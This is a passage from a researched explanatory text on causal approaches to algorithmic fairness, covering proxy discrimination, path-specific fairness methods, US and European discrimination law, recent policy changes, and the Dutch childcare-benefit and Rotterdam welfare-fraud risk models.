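Prediction is an even weaker justification when the recorded outcome may be unreliable. In the COMPAS data, 52 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants are recorded as reoffending. Chiappa and Isaac argue that policing affects both the prior arrests that a model may use as a feature and the later arrests that it tries to predict.

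Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups commit another offence. Police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, so the records show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 percent. A perfect predictor of these records would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. But it would also reproduce the whole 10-point gap that policing created. Chiappa and Isaac therefore think that too little attention was given to how the data came about in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over error rates and calibration.

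Requiring a factor to be relevant to the task is stricter than requiring it to predict the outcome. A driver's childhood address may predict accidents, but it doesn't measure something the job needs, as a driving test does. Duke Power's diploma rule was wrong for the same reason, since the diploma had little to do with the work.

A relevant feature can carry the effects of earlier discrimination. An entrance test may measure skills that law students need and also reflect who went to a good school or could pay for coaching. A law school that wants students who will cope in their first year has a reason to use the whole score. A law school that wants students who will become good lawyers after three years of teaching might discount the part that came from coaching. The relevance of the score depends on the law school's aim, so people who disagree about the aim will also disagree about how much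 of the score to use.

Grabowicz and colleagues consider a salary that equals a person's skills plus a bonus for being White, and argue that a bank should correct the salary before using it. The correction is reasonable if the salary is supposed to measure skill. But borrowers repay loans out of their actual salary, so a bank assessing whether someone can afford the payments has a good reason to use the uncorrected figure.

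Another defence of a causal route is that the person chose the feature it passes through. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to see voluntary features as fair, and their example is department choice at Berkeley. An applicant to a crowded department could have found out that the odds were poor, and a woman who chose another department would have had better odds. Ignoring the choice would also be unfair to men who applied to the same department.

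But people choose among the options that others give them. If a department is known for treating women badly, it has helped to cause a woman's choice to avoid it. Even a completely free choice doesn't justify every response to it. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a college that lowers the admission rates of the departments that more women choose. The arrow from sex to department might be harmless in that case, but the arrow from department to admission would be unfair. Choice explains only part of the route through prior arrests, because people can choose whether to break the law but not how closely the police watch them.

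The decision-maker may also argue that it did not cause the underlying inequality. Chiappa and Isaac think that rejections due to applicants' choice of department could be fair on the college's part but unfair on society's. An admissions committee can't change how schools taught its applicants mathematics, and it rarely knows enough about each applicant to compensate for differences in teaching.

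Every institution can use this defence in turn. The university can blame schools, and the employer can blame the university, while the same person bears the disadvantage each time. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the institution. The university may have decided how many places the English department had, even though a Berkeley committee did not. The police who made the prior arrests a court relies on are part of the same justice system as the court. A college also chose to require a test, even if it did not cause the gap in scores.

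Relevance seems the best of these defences, because it can rule out features that merely predict and it doesn't depend on who caused the inequality. It still requires someone to state and defend the purpose of the decision, and it leaves open how much weight a relevant feature should get.

### How an accepted feature can carry too much

Most path-specific methods require the effect along rejected routes to be zero but don't limit the effect along accepted routes. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a lender can then discriminate through an accepted route, as banks did with redlining. If the analyst accepts postcode as relevant to repayment, the lender can give it ten times the weight it should have and still pass the test. Jung and colleagues note that controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining, just as controlling for the diploma hides the effect of Duke Power's rule.

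This can happen without anyone intending it. In an example from Grabowicz and colleagues, clerks set interest rates using salary and race but ignore postcode:

interest rate = base rate − salary − race.

Race is 1 for White borrowers and −1 for the others, and the two groups are equally large. Salary and postcode are scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a higher postcode score means a wealthier area. On average, White borrowers pay 2 points less.

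The bank then deletes race and trains a model on the clerks' decisions. If the correlation between race and postcode is 0.6, and salary is unrelated to both, the model learns

interest rate = base rate − salary − 0.6 × postcode.

Postcode did not influence the clerks, but the model uses it to partly replace race, which the bank deleted. The average postcode score is 0.6 for White borrowers and −0.6 for the others, so White borrowers still pay 0.72 points less. An analyst who accepts postcode as a justified causal route would find nothing wrong with this gap.

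Grabowicz and colleagues prevent this by training the model with race included, so that postcode doesn't pick up race's influence. They then calculate each applicant's rate under every race and average the results, weighted by the population's racial mix. In the example, this removes race and leaves postcode with a weight of zero. But the method preserves whatever weight postcode had in the old decisions. If the clerks had practised redlining, the new model would continue it unless somebody first classified that use of postcode as unfair.

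The legal scholar Ian Ayres has suggested keeping possible proxies in the analysis but capping their weights at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues think any cap would be hard to choose and defend. Their risk-adjusted analysis of police frisks needs no cap because it counts each feature only as far as it helps predict risk.

### Matching the effect in the real outcome

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a similar limit for causal routes. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along a rejected route, and its effect on the prediction along an accepted route must equal its effect on the real outcome along that route.

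For example, suppose a lender's applicants all earn the same and live in either Northside or Southside. In Northside 92 percent repay, compared with 88 percent in Southside. Northside is home to 80 percent of the White applicants and 30 percent of the Black applicants, so postcode creates a racial gap in repayment of 4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 percentage points. If the lender's model gives Northside applicants a score of 92 percent and Southside applicants a score of 52 percent, the racial gap in scores is 40 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 20 percentage points. An analyst who accepts postcode as a justified route would still object to 18 of those points, because the difference in repayment between the two areas accounts for only 2.

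Even with correct scores, a cut-off can widen the gap. If the lender approves only people with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying, it approves everyone in Northside and nobody in Southside, which creates a racial gap of 50 percentage points. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish two versions of business necessity, the legal defence that a practice with unequal effects serves a legitimate need. Under weak business necessity, the score may reproduce the gap in the real outcome, but the cut-off must not change that gap. Under strong business necessity, the cut-off may change that gap by any amount.

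| Status of the route through postcode | Required gap in scores | Required gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 points | 0 points |
| Weak business necessity | 2 points | 2 points |
| Strong business necessity | 2 points | No limit (50 points with this cut-off) |

Strong business necessity partly reopens the loophole, since a lender could choose a cut-off between the two areas' scores. Weak business necessity is oddly strict, and no cut-off passes it in this example. Even a cut-off of 85 percent, which would approve every applicant and leave no racial gap, would fail because the gap in approvals has to be exactly 2 points. It would make more sense to treat the effect on the real outcome as a maximum. Plecko and Bareinboim seem to do this in practice, because they find no cause for concern in a COMPAS effect that they describe as lower for the score than for actual reoffending.

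The limits apply only after someone has decided which routes to accept. In their 2023 article, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows racial differences in COMPAS predictions that come from age and sex, but not those that come from criminal records. Criminal records accounted for 5.1 points of the racial gap in recorded reoffending and 7.7 points of the gap in Northpointe's predictions. Because the court rejects this route, the limit is zero and the predictions fail the test. If the court accepted it, the limit would be 5.1 points. Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of accepted routes arbitrary.

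The two COMPAS analyses differ on whether the effect through criminal records was larger for the predictions or for reoffending, so it is unclear whether the predictions would exceed the higher limit. The direct route is easier to judge because it accounted for 6 points of the gap in predictions and almost none of the gap in reoffending, so accepting it as justified would hardly have helped Northpointe.

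According to the 2023 article, rejecting every route leads towards demographic parity, and accepting every route leads towards calibration. When the researchers built COMPAS predictors with different sets of accepted routes, rejecting both the indirect and the spurious routes gave the smallest racial gap in predictions but the worst calibration. Accepting both gave the largest gap and the best calibration.

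### The price of closing a route

Someone deciding whether to close a route may want to know how much accuracy it would cost. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, call this cost the path-specific excess loss:

PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ(S′), Y)] − E[L(Ŷ(S), Y)].

S is the set of routes already closed, and S′ is the set after one more is closed. Ŷ(S) is the most accurate predictor with the routes in S closed, and Y is the outcome. L measures the prediction error, for instance as the squared difference between Ŷ(S) and Y, and E is the average.

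Suppose the lender's applicants now have different incomes, and half are White and half are Black. A high income raises the chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. Of the White applicants, 60 percent have a high income, compared with 40 percent of the Black applicants. Living in Northside still adds 4 points. To close a route through a feature, the lender replaces each applicant's contribution from that feature with the average contribution.

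- Closing the route through income gives everyone 10 points instead of 20 or 0. Each prediction changes by 0.1, so the average squared error rises by 0.1² = 0.01. The racial gap in predictions falls by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points.
- Closing the route through postcode gives everyone 2.2 points, because 55 percent of all applicants live in Northside. Predictions change by 0.018 in Northside and 0.022 in Southside, so the average squared error rises by about 0.0004. The racial gap falls by 2 points.

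Closing the postcode route therefore removes half as much of the gap but loses only about one twenty-fifth as much accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim compare routes by dividing the reduction in the gap by the loss of accuracy. In 2018 US census data on salaries, closing the indirect route from sex lost the most accuracy, while closing the direct route reduced the gap most for each unit of accuracy lost.

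The increase in squared error from closing a route can depend on the order in which the routes are closed. If income and postcode are unrelated within each racial group, closing the postcode route after the income route adds about 0.0008, twice as much as closing it first. This is because the two changes tend to push the same people's predictions in the same direction, and squaring makes large errors count for more. Plečko and Bareinboim deal with this by averaging the increase over all possible orders.

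Some researchers conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, while others have found the trade-off negligible in practice. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of fairness criterion. Studies that find no trade-off often use equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies, so an accurate model may lose little accuracy by meeting it. Closing a causal route, however, can make even a perfect predictor less accurate.

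Excess loss can show that closing a route adds little prediction error, but a large increase in error doesn't justify keeping the route open. The increase depends on the label, which may be biased, as when a health system uses spending as a proxy for medical need. In the policing example, the two groups are equally likely to reoffend, but the records show rates of 20 and 10 percent. Suppose the groups are equally large and a model predicts those recorded rates. Closing the route from group to prediction would give everyone a score of 15 percent. Each prediction would move 0.05 away from the recorded rate, so the average squared error against the records would rise by 0.05² = 0.0025.

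In each group, 40 percent of people actually commit offences. Measured against those offences, the same change would reduce the average squared error from 0.3050 to 0.3025, whereas it had appeared to increase the error by 0.0025. A court usually has no record of the offences that police missed, so it would see only the apparent increase. Requiring the prediction to match the recorded outcome would not help either, because an analyst who accepted the route would then have to preserve the 10-point gap that policing created.

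## How discrimination law draws the line

In a discrimination lawsuit, a court decides whether a protected attribute influenced a decision in a way the law forbids. US law has two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more, without a good enough reason. They involve different causal questions, and neither matches a technical test exactly.

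### Changing the person and nothing else

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". Pearl's version of the question, which Kohler-Hausmann attacks, comes from this ruling. The court added that employees don't have to show that someone of another race replaced them, because the test is how the employer would have treated the same employee if that employee's race had been different.

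In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It used the test to decide that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. An event can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't escape liability by pointing to another reason that also mattered.

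In Bostock v. Clayton County, the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing an employee's sex. The majority held fixed the sex the employee is attracted to, comparing a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Alito, dissenting, held sexual orientation fixed by adding a woman who is attracted to women. The employer would fire her too, which suggests that the reason is sexual orientation and not sex. The choice between these comparisons depends on how to read the statute, so no experiment could settle it.

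A paired-input test fits the but-for question well, but an average gap is weak evidence about one plaintiff. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 2,400 applicants with Black-sounding names but accepted 953 (about 40 percent) of their counterparts with White-sounding names. It rejected about 1,900 applicants with White-sounding names but accepted 443 (about 23 percent) of their counterparts with Black-sounding names. A plaintiff normally has to show that discrimination is more likely than not, so the 40 percent figure would not be enough alone. Rerunning the plaintiff's own file under another name would be much better evidence, as long as the unchanged file gets the same answer every time.

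Disparate treatment usually also requires intent. An employer who puts sex into a formula meets this requirement even without hostility towards women. When a model learns a proxy that no engineer chose or noticed, it is much less clear that anyone had the required intent.

### Accurate statistics can still be forbidden

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension fund pays the average woman for longer. Los Angeles therefore required female employees of its water and power department to contribute almost 15 percent more than men. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled the practice unlawful, because many women do not live longer than the average man.

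The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let governments make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down the exception because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment, not because it found the data wrong. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012.

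The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if more men drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. In causal terms, the ruling barred sex from affecting prices directly but still allowed it to affect them through the choice of car. A model that predicts accidents well can therefore be unlawful because it uses sex, even though a model that doesn't use sex could lawfully produce a similar gap in prices.

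### The stages of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against employment discrimination. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into it in *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma rule, and Congress wrote the claim into the statute in 1991. A case can turn on four things:

1. The plaintiff shows a disparity between groups.
2. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice that causes it.
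3. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less disparity.

Here, the court's causal question is how the gap would change if the employer dropped its rule. Answering it doesn't require imagining anyone as a member of another race. Even Holland could accept the rule as a cause. The *Griggs* ruling cited the 1960 census, in which 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The diploma rule therefore excluded 66 percent of white men and 88 percent of Black men, and dropping it would have removed that barrier for both groups.

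Unequal schooling was also a but-for cause of that gap. This matters because the Supreme Court, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), called for "robust causality" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The plaintiff had shown that Texas approved tax credits for 49.7 percent of proposed low-income housing units in the areas with the fewest white residents, and for 37.4 percent in the areas with the most. The plaintiff lost when the case returned to the trial court because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the difference.

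The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, goes further and would require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices". Read strictly, this requirement would have defeated the plaintiffs in *Griggs*, since the diploma rule excluded more Black workers only because of unequal schooling. Under a more workable reading, plaintiffs would have to show that the disparity would shrink if the employer dropped the practice.

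Identifying a practice can be hard when a model combines thousands of features. Under the 1991 law, a plaintiff who shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process as one practice. An applicant might therefore be able to challenge a score without finding the proxy inside it.

An employer also can't defend one discriminatory step by compensating for it later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and about 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test challenge it. An audit that compared only final promotion rates would have missed the disparity in test results, much as a total gap between groups can hide causal effects that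 cancel each other out.

### How necessary a practice must be

Plecko and Bareinboim's formal versions of business necessity limit the size of an effect, whereas the legal defence depends on whether the practice serves the employer's needs. In *Griggs*, Duke Power's intelligence test and diploma rule both failed this legal standard.

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer can validate a selection method by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it samples the work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. Prediction is easy to demonstrate for a machine learning model, because developers train it to predict. But if performance is measured by a biased manager's ratings, the model can predict those ratings well by reproducing the manager's bias.

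The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a far lower standard. Under its reading, a practice needs only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively related to the job. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness. Almost any predictive feature would also meet this standard.

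The opinion also requires plaintiffs to prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account. In the lending example with incomes and postcodes, blocking the influence through postcodes reduced accuracy very little, but a lender could still argue that this alternative is slightly less effective. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* describes state rules under which plaintiffs may win with a less discriminatory alternative even if it is not equally effective.

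These changes reflect the view that disparate impact should serve only as evidence of hidden intent. That view suits machine learning badly, because a model can acquire a harmful proxy without anyone intending it to, though it could suit a case about a manager who picks a pointless test to keep people out.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law separates direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence outside specific exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements, although the rules on age are more permissive. The outcome of a case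 can therefore depend on whether a court classifies the discrimination as direct or indirect.

Under UK law, which derives partly from EU directives, claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40 percent of the rate for white candidates. Nobody knew why. The court held that showing the disadvantage was enough and that the employer then had to justify the test. The law did not require an auditor to split the gap into causal routes.

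Direct discrimination does not require an intent to discriminate. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. Although the council meant to help people on low incomes, the House of Lords ruled that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

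In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. They say some systems that rely on proxies discriminate directly, even though nobody designed them to and the protected attribute is not an input. If so, a company couldn't defend such a system by showing that it was accurate and served a legitimate aim.

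The argument is strongest when a feature matches the group exactly, as pension age did for people aged 61. Most learned proxies match less closely. A postcode may be strongly associated with ethnicity and still include many people from other groups, and British courts have usually looked for an exact match before calling a criterion inherently discriminatory. The reason for using the proxy can matter too. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district. The Court of Justice said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the practice also affected residents who were not Roma.

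### Correcting an influence can be unlawful

Deleting race from a model's inputs helps a company defend against a disparate treatment claim, but it can leave a disparate impact in place or even create one, as it did for the car insurer. But if the insurer uses race to correct its prices, two drivers with the same car pay different prices because of their race.

In employment, the 1991 law expressly forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The separate cut-offs of 75 and 69 that made the law school's ranking counterfactually fair would be illegal for an employer's hiring test. So would the group-specific cut-offs that Nilforoshan and colleagues found efficient.

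Rejecting a test because of its results can be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate impact case.

Changing a model before using it seems safer than changing individuals' scores afterwards. Grabowicz and colleagues' method uses race in training but averages over it when scoring an applicant, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object if the aim was to change the racial balance, since it treats neutral actions with that purpose as intentional discrimination. A company that wants only to stop postcode from standing in for race has a better response to that objection,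 because it is removing an influence of race and need not aim for a particular racial balance.

An organisation also needs information about race to measure its influence on decisions and to check whether a criterion works as a proxy for it. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages and certain self-tests, which is one reason auditors guess race from names and addresses. The Department of Justice (2025) objects that the risk of disparate impact liability pushes organisations to analyse racial outcomes and then act on them. But as Pillsbury's *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out, in July 2025 the attorney general had advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

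### A bias audit without a causal test

New York City has enforced its bias-audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor examine them every year and must publish a summary. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but people often compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

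The company that hired 36 percent of women and 52 percent of men has a ratio of 0.69, whether it looked only at certificates or favoured men directly. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio for Black-sounding names was about 0.98, although the paired test showed that names affected its decisions. This kind of audit is useful for finding large gaps, but it cannot show whether a tool engages in disparate treatment.

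### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy has changed sharply. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), agencies warned that automated systems could discriminate by picking up correlations with protected groups. The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order of 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws. New rules followed in several areas:

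- **Federal funding.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its money on 10 December 2025. The Commerce Department did the same on 16 April 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), as did the Department of Transportation (2026) on 11 June.
- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from its lending rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date.
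- **Housing.** The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact rules and leave the question to the courts.
- **Employment.** The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Ogletree Deakins.

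The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under the federal funding rules, so when an agency drops its rule, nobody is left to enforce it. But workers can sue employers themselves under Title VII, and a job applicant is using it to sue the software company Workday.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that the June opinion does not amend Title VII or bind federal courts. It also reports a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who argue that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They call disparate impact one of the few legal protections that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

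### State rules and the EU's AI Act

States can keep or strengthen their own rules. DCI Consulting reports that an Illinois amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these decisions, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and require employers to keep records for four years. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a lawsuit, but the rules do not prescribe a causal method.

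Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the bill divides liability between developers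 and users in proportion to fault.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(5) lets them process specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Data on sex and age is not in the specially protected category, so ordinary data protection rules cover it.

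The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data for bias checks beyond high-risk systems.

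## Deployed systems in which the attribute or its marker changed the score

In four well-known cases, investigators or insiders found that a protected attribute, or an obvious marker of one, changed the output of an organisation's own system. Dutch officials used two of the systems to choose whose benefits to check, and Italian insurers used theirs to set prices. The fourth, Amazon's recruiting tool, was an experiment, and it is unclear whether it affected any applicant.

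### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive government money towards childcare. The tax service pays it in advance and checks entitlement later, so a mistake can leave parents with a large debt. In 2013 it began using a model to pick out doubtful applications before paying. The model learned from past applications known to be correct or incorrect, and it scored new ones using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored high. A high score could delay payment and lead to a request for documents.

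One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The evidence is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). In July 2017 the tax service had told the authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits department conceded that earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. The authority then obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points that each indicator adds or subtracts.

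The May 2018 scorecard adds 8 points for one value of the nationality indicator and subtracts 1 for the other. It labels the values only as 1 and 0, but the authority states that being non-Dutch raised the score, so a non-Dutch applicant presumably scored 9 points more than a Dutch applicant with the same details. If staff checked every application with at least 150 points (an invented cut-off), a Dutch parent's application with 145 points would escape the check, while the same application from a parent without Dutch nationality would score 154 and be held up. Because the score is a sum of points, anyone with the scorecard can see the direct effect of nationality on it. Finding out how often those 9 points changed who was checked would require rescoring the real applications.

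The scorecards and training records prove that the model used nationality from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax service says the practice went back to 2013, but it kept no records of the earlier training. It dropped the indicator because retraining showed that nationality no longer helped predict incorrect applications, not because anyone had judged it unfair.

The justification for using nationality was that foreign parents must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. The authority accepted that the tax service needs to know nationality when it decides whether someone qualifies. But the indicator was a crude proxy for lawful residence because it treated all foreigners alike. A French mother registered in a Dutch town and a Canadian father with a valid residence permit can both qualify, yet each got the same extra points as someone with no right to stay. An indicator that combined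 nationality with registration or a permit would have been closer to the legal rule. The authority therefore concluded that the model discriminated by nationality without an objective justification.

The authority did not find racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the tax service had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* goes further and describes the use of nationality as racial profiling.

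### The model's part in the benefits scandal

The model is often blamed for a much larger scandal. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Dutch authorities wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, a disproportionate number of them from immigrant backgrounds, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Officials also used nationality without the model. In January 2014, while investigating suspected organised fraud, they requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. They noted no link between nationality and abuse in their summary. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this and similar searches discriminatory too, but the searches are not evidence about the model because officials chose to run them.

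Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds that the risk model would select someone of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other people. For the team that pursued organised fraud, the ratio was 16.10. The model's ratio had fallen to 5.74 by 2018. These ratios are unadjusted, and the nationality indicator cannot fully explain them, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the indicator counted them as Dutch.

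Dual nationality causes similar confusion. The scorecards show that the model never used Dutch citizens' second nationalities during the documented period. However, the tax service did unlawfully keep records of them, and IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* puts dual nationality at the centre of the case.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed €2.75 million in fines on the finance minister. A separate €3.7 million fine followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The blacklist covered far more than childcare benefits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Only the 2021 fines concern the model, and they also cover the stored second nationalities and the searches by officials.

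### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that their payments were unlawful. Each year it investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some had to send in bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries (*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, and it handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action.

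The city refused to release the training data but sent charts summarising it. The journalists found real records, without names, in the code behind the charts. They then had everything they needed to run the model on real people's files.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists tested a model made of 500 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model takes 315 inputs, and the effect of being a woman depends on a person's other answers, so it can't be read off as a fixed number of points, as it can in the Dutch tax service's scorecard. The journalists therefore scored two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of the original data, and did the same for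 other inputs.

| Input changed, with everything else held fixed | Result |
|---|---|
| Man to woman | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Oldest to youngest age tested | Average score rises from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Strong to poor Dutch, across all the inputs that measure it | About 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Language requirement passed 720 days ago to not passed | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged |

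Comparing the real men and women in the data would have understated the effect of sex. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, about half the difference that sex made on its own, so other characteristics must have partly offset it. The same kind of comparison would have overstated the effect of parenthood. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but setting everyone's number of children to one and changing nothing else raised the rate to only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from characteristics that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

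The journalists also changed several inputs at once. The model flagged more than five times as many people when those inputs described everyone as a migrant mother as when they described everyone as a single Dutch man.

Lighthouse Reports describes these results as discrimination by ethnicity as well as sex and age. The evidence for sex and age is direct, because both are inputs. For ethnicity, the journalists changed language skills, which are only a proxy. This proxy is probably strong among welfare recipients, about half of whom nationally have a non-Western migration background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has also said that selecting people by language indirectly discriminates by origin. But the city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also struggle to read and write Dutch.

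Some of the imaginary people were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The result for age is especially doubtful as a description of how the model treated typical young claimants, because only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. But the model is also harder to defend because its higher risk scores for young people were based on so few examples.

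The city's internal evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than choosing people at random, which weakens the city's defence that finding changes in people's circumstances early spares them larger repayments later. The journalists did not receive the results of past investigations, so they could not check whether the women or young people the model flagged had broken the rules more often. Even those results might have misled them, because some of the investigations had started with anonymous tips or targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

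Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Its code included a script to check whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had warned that some of the data risked producing biased results.

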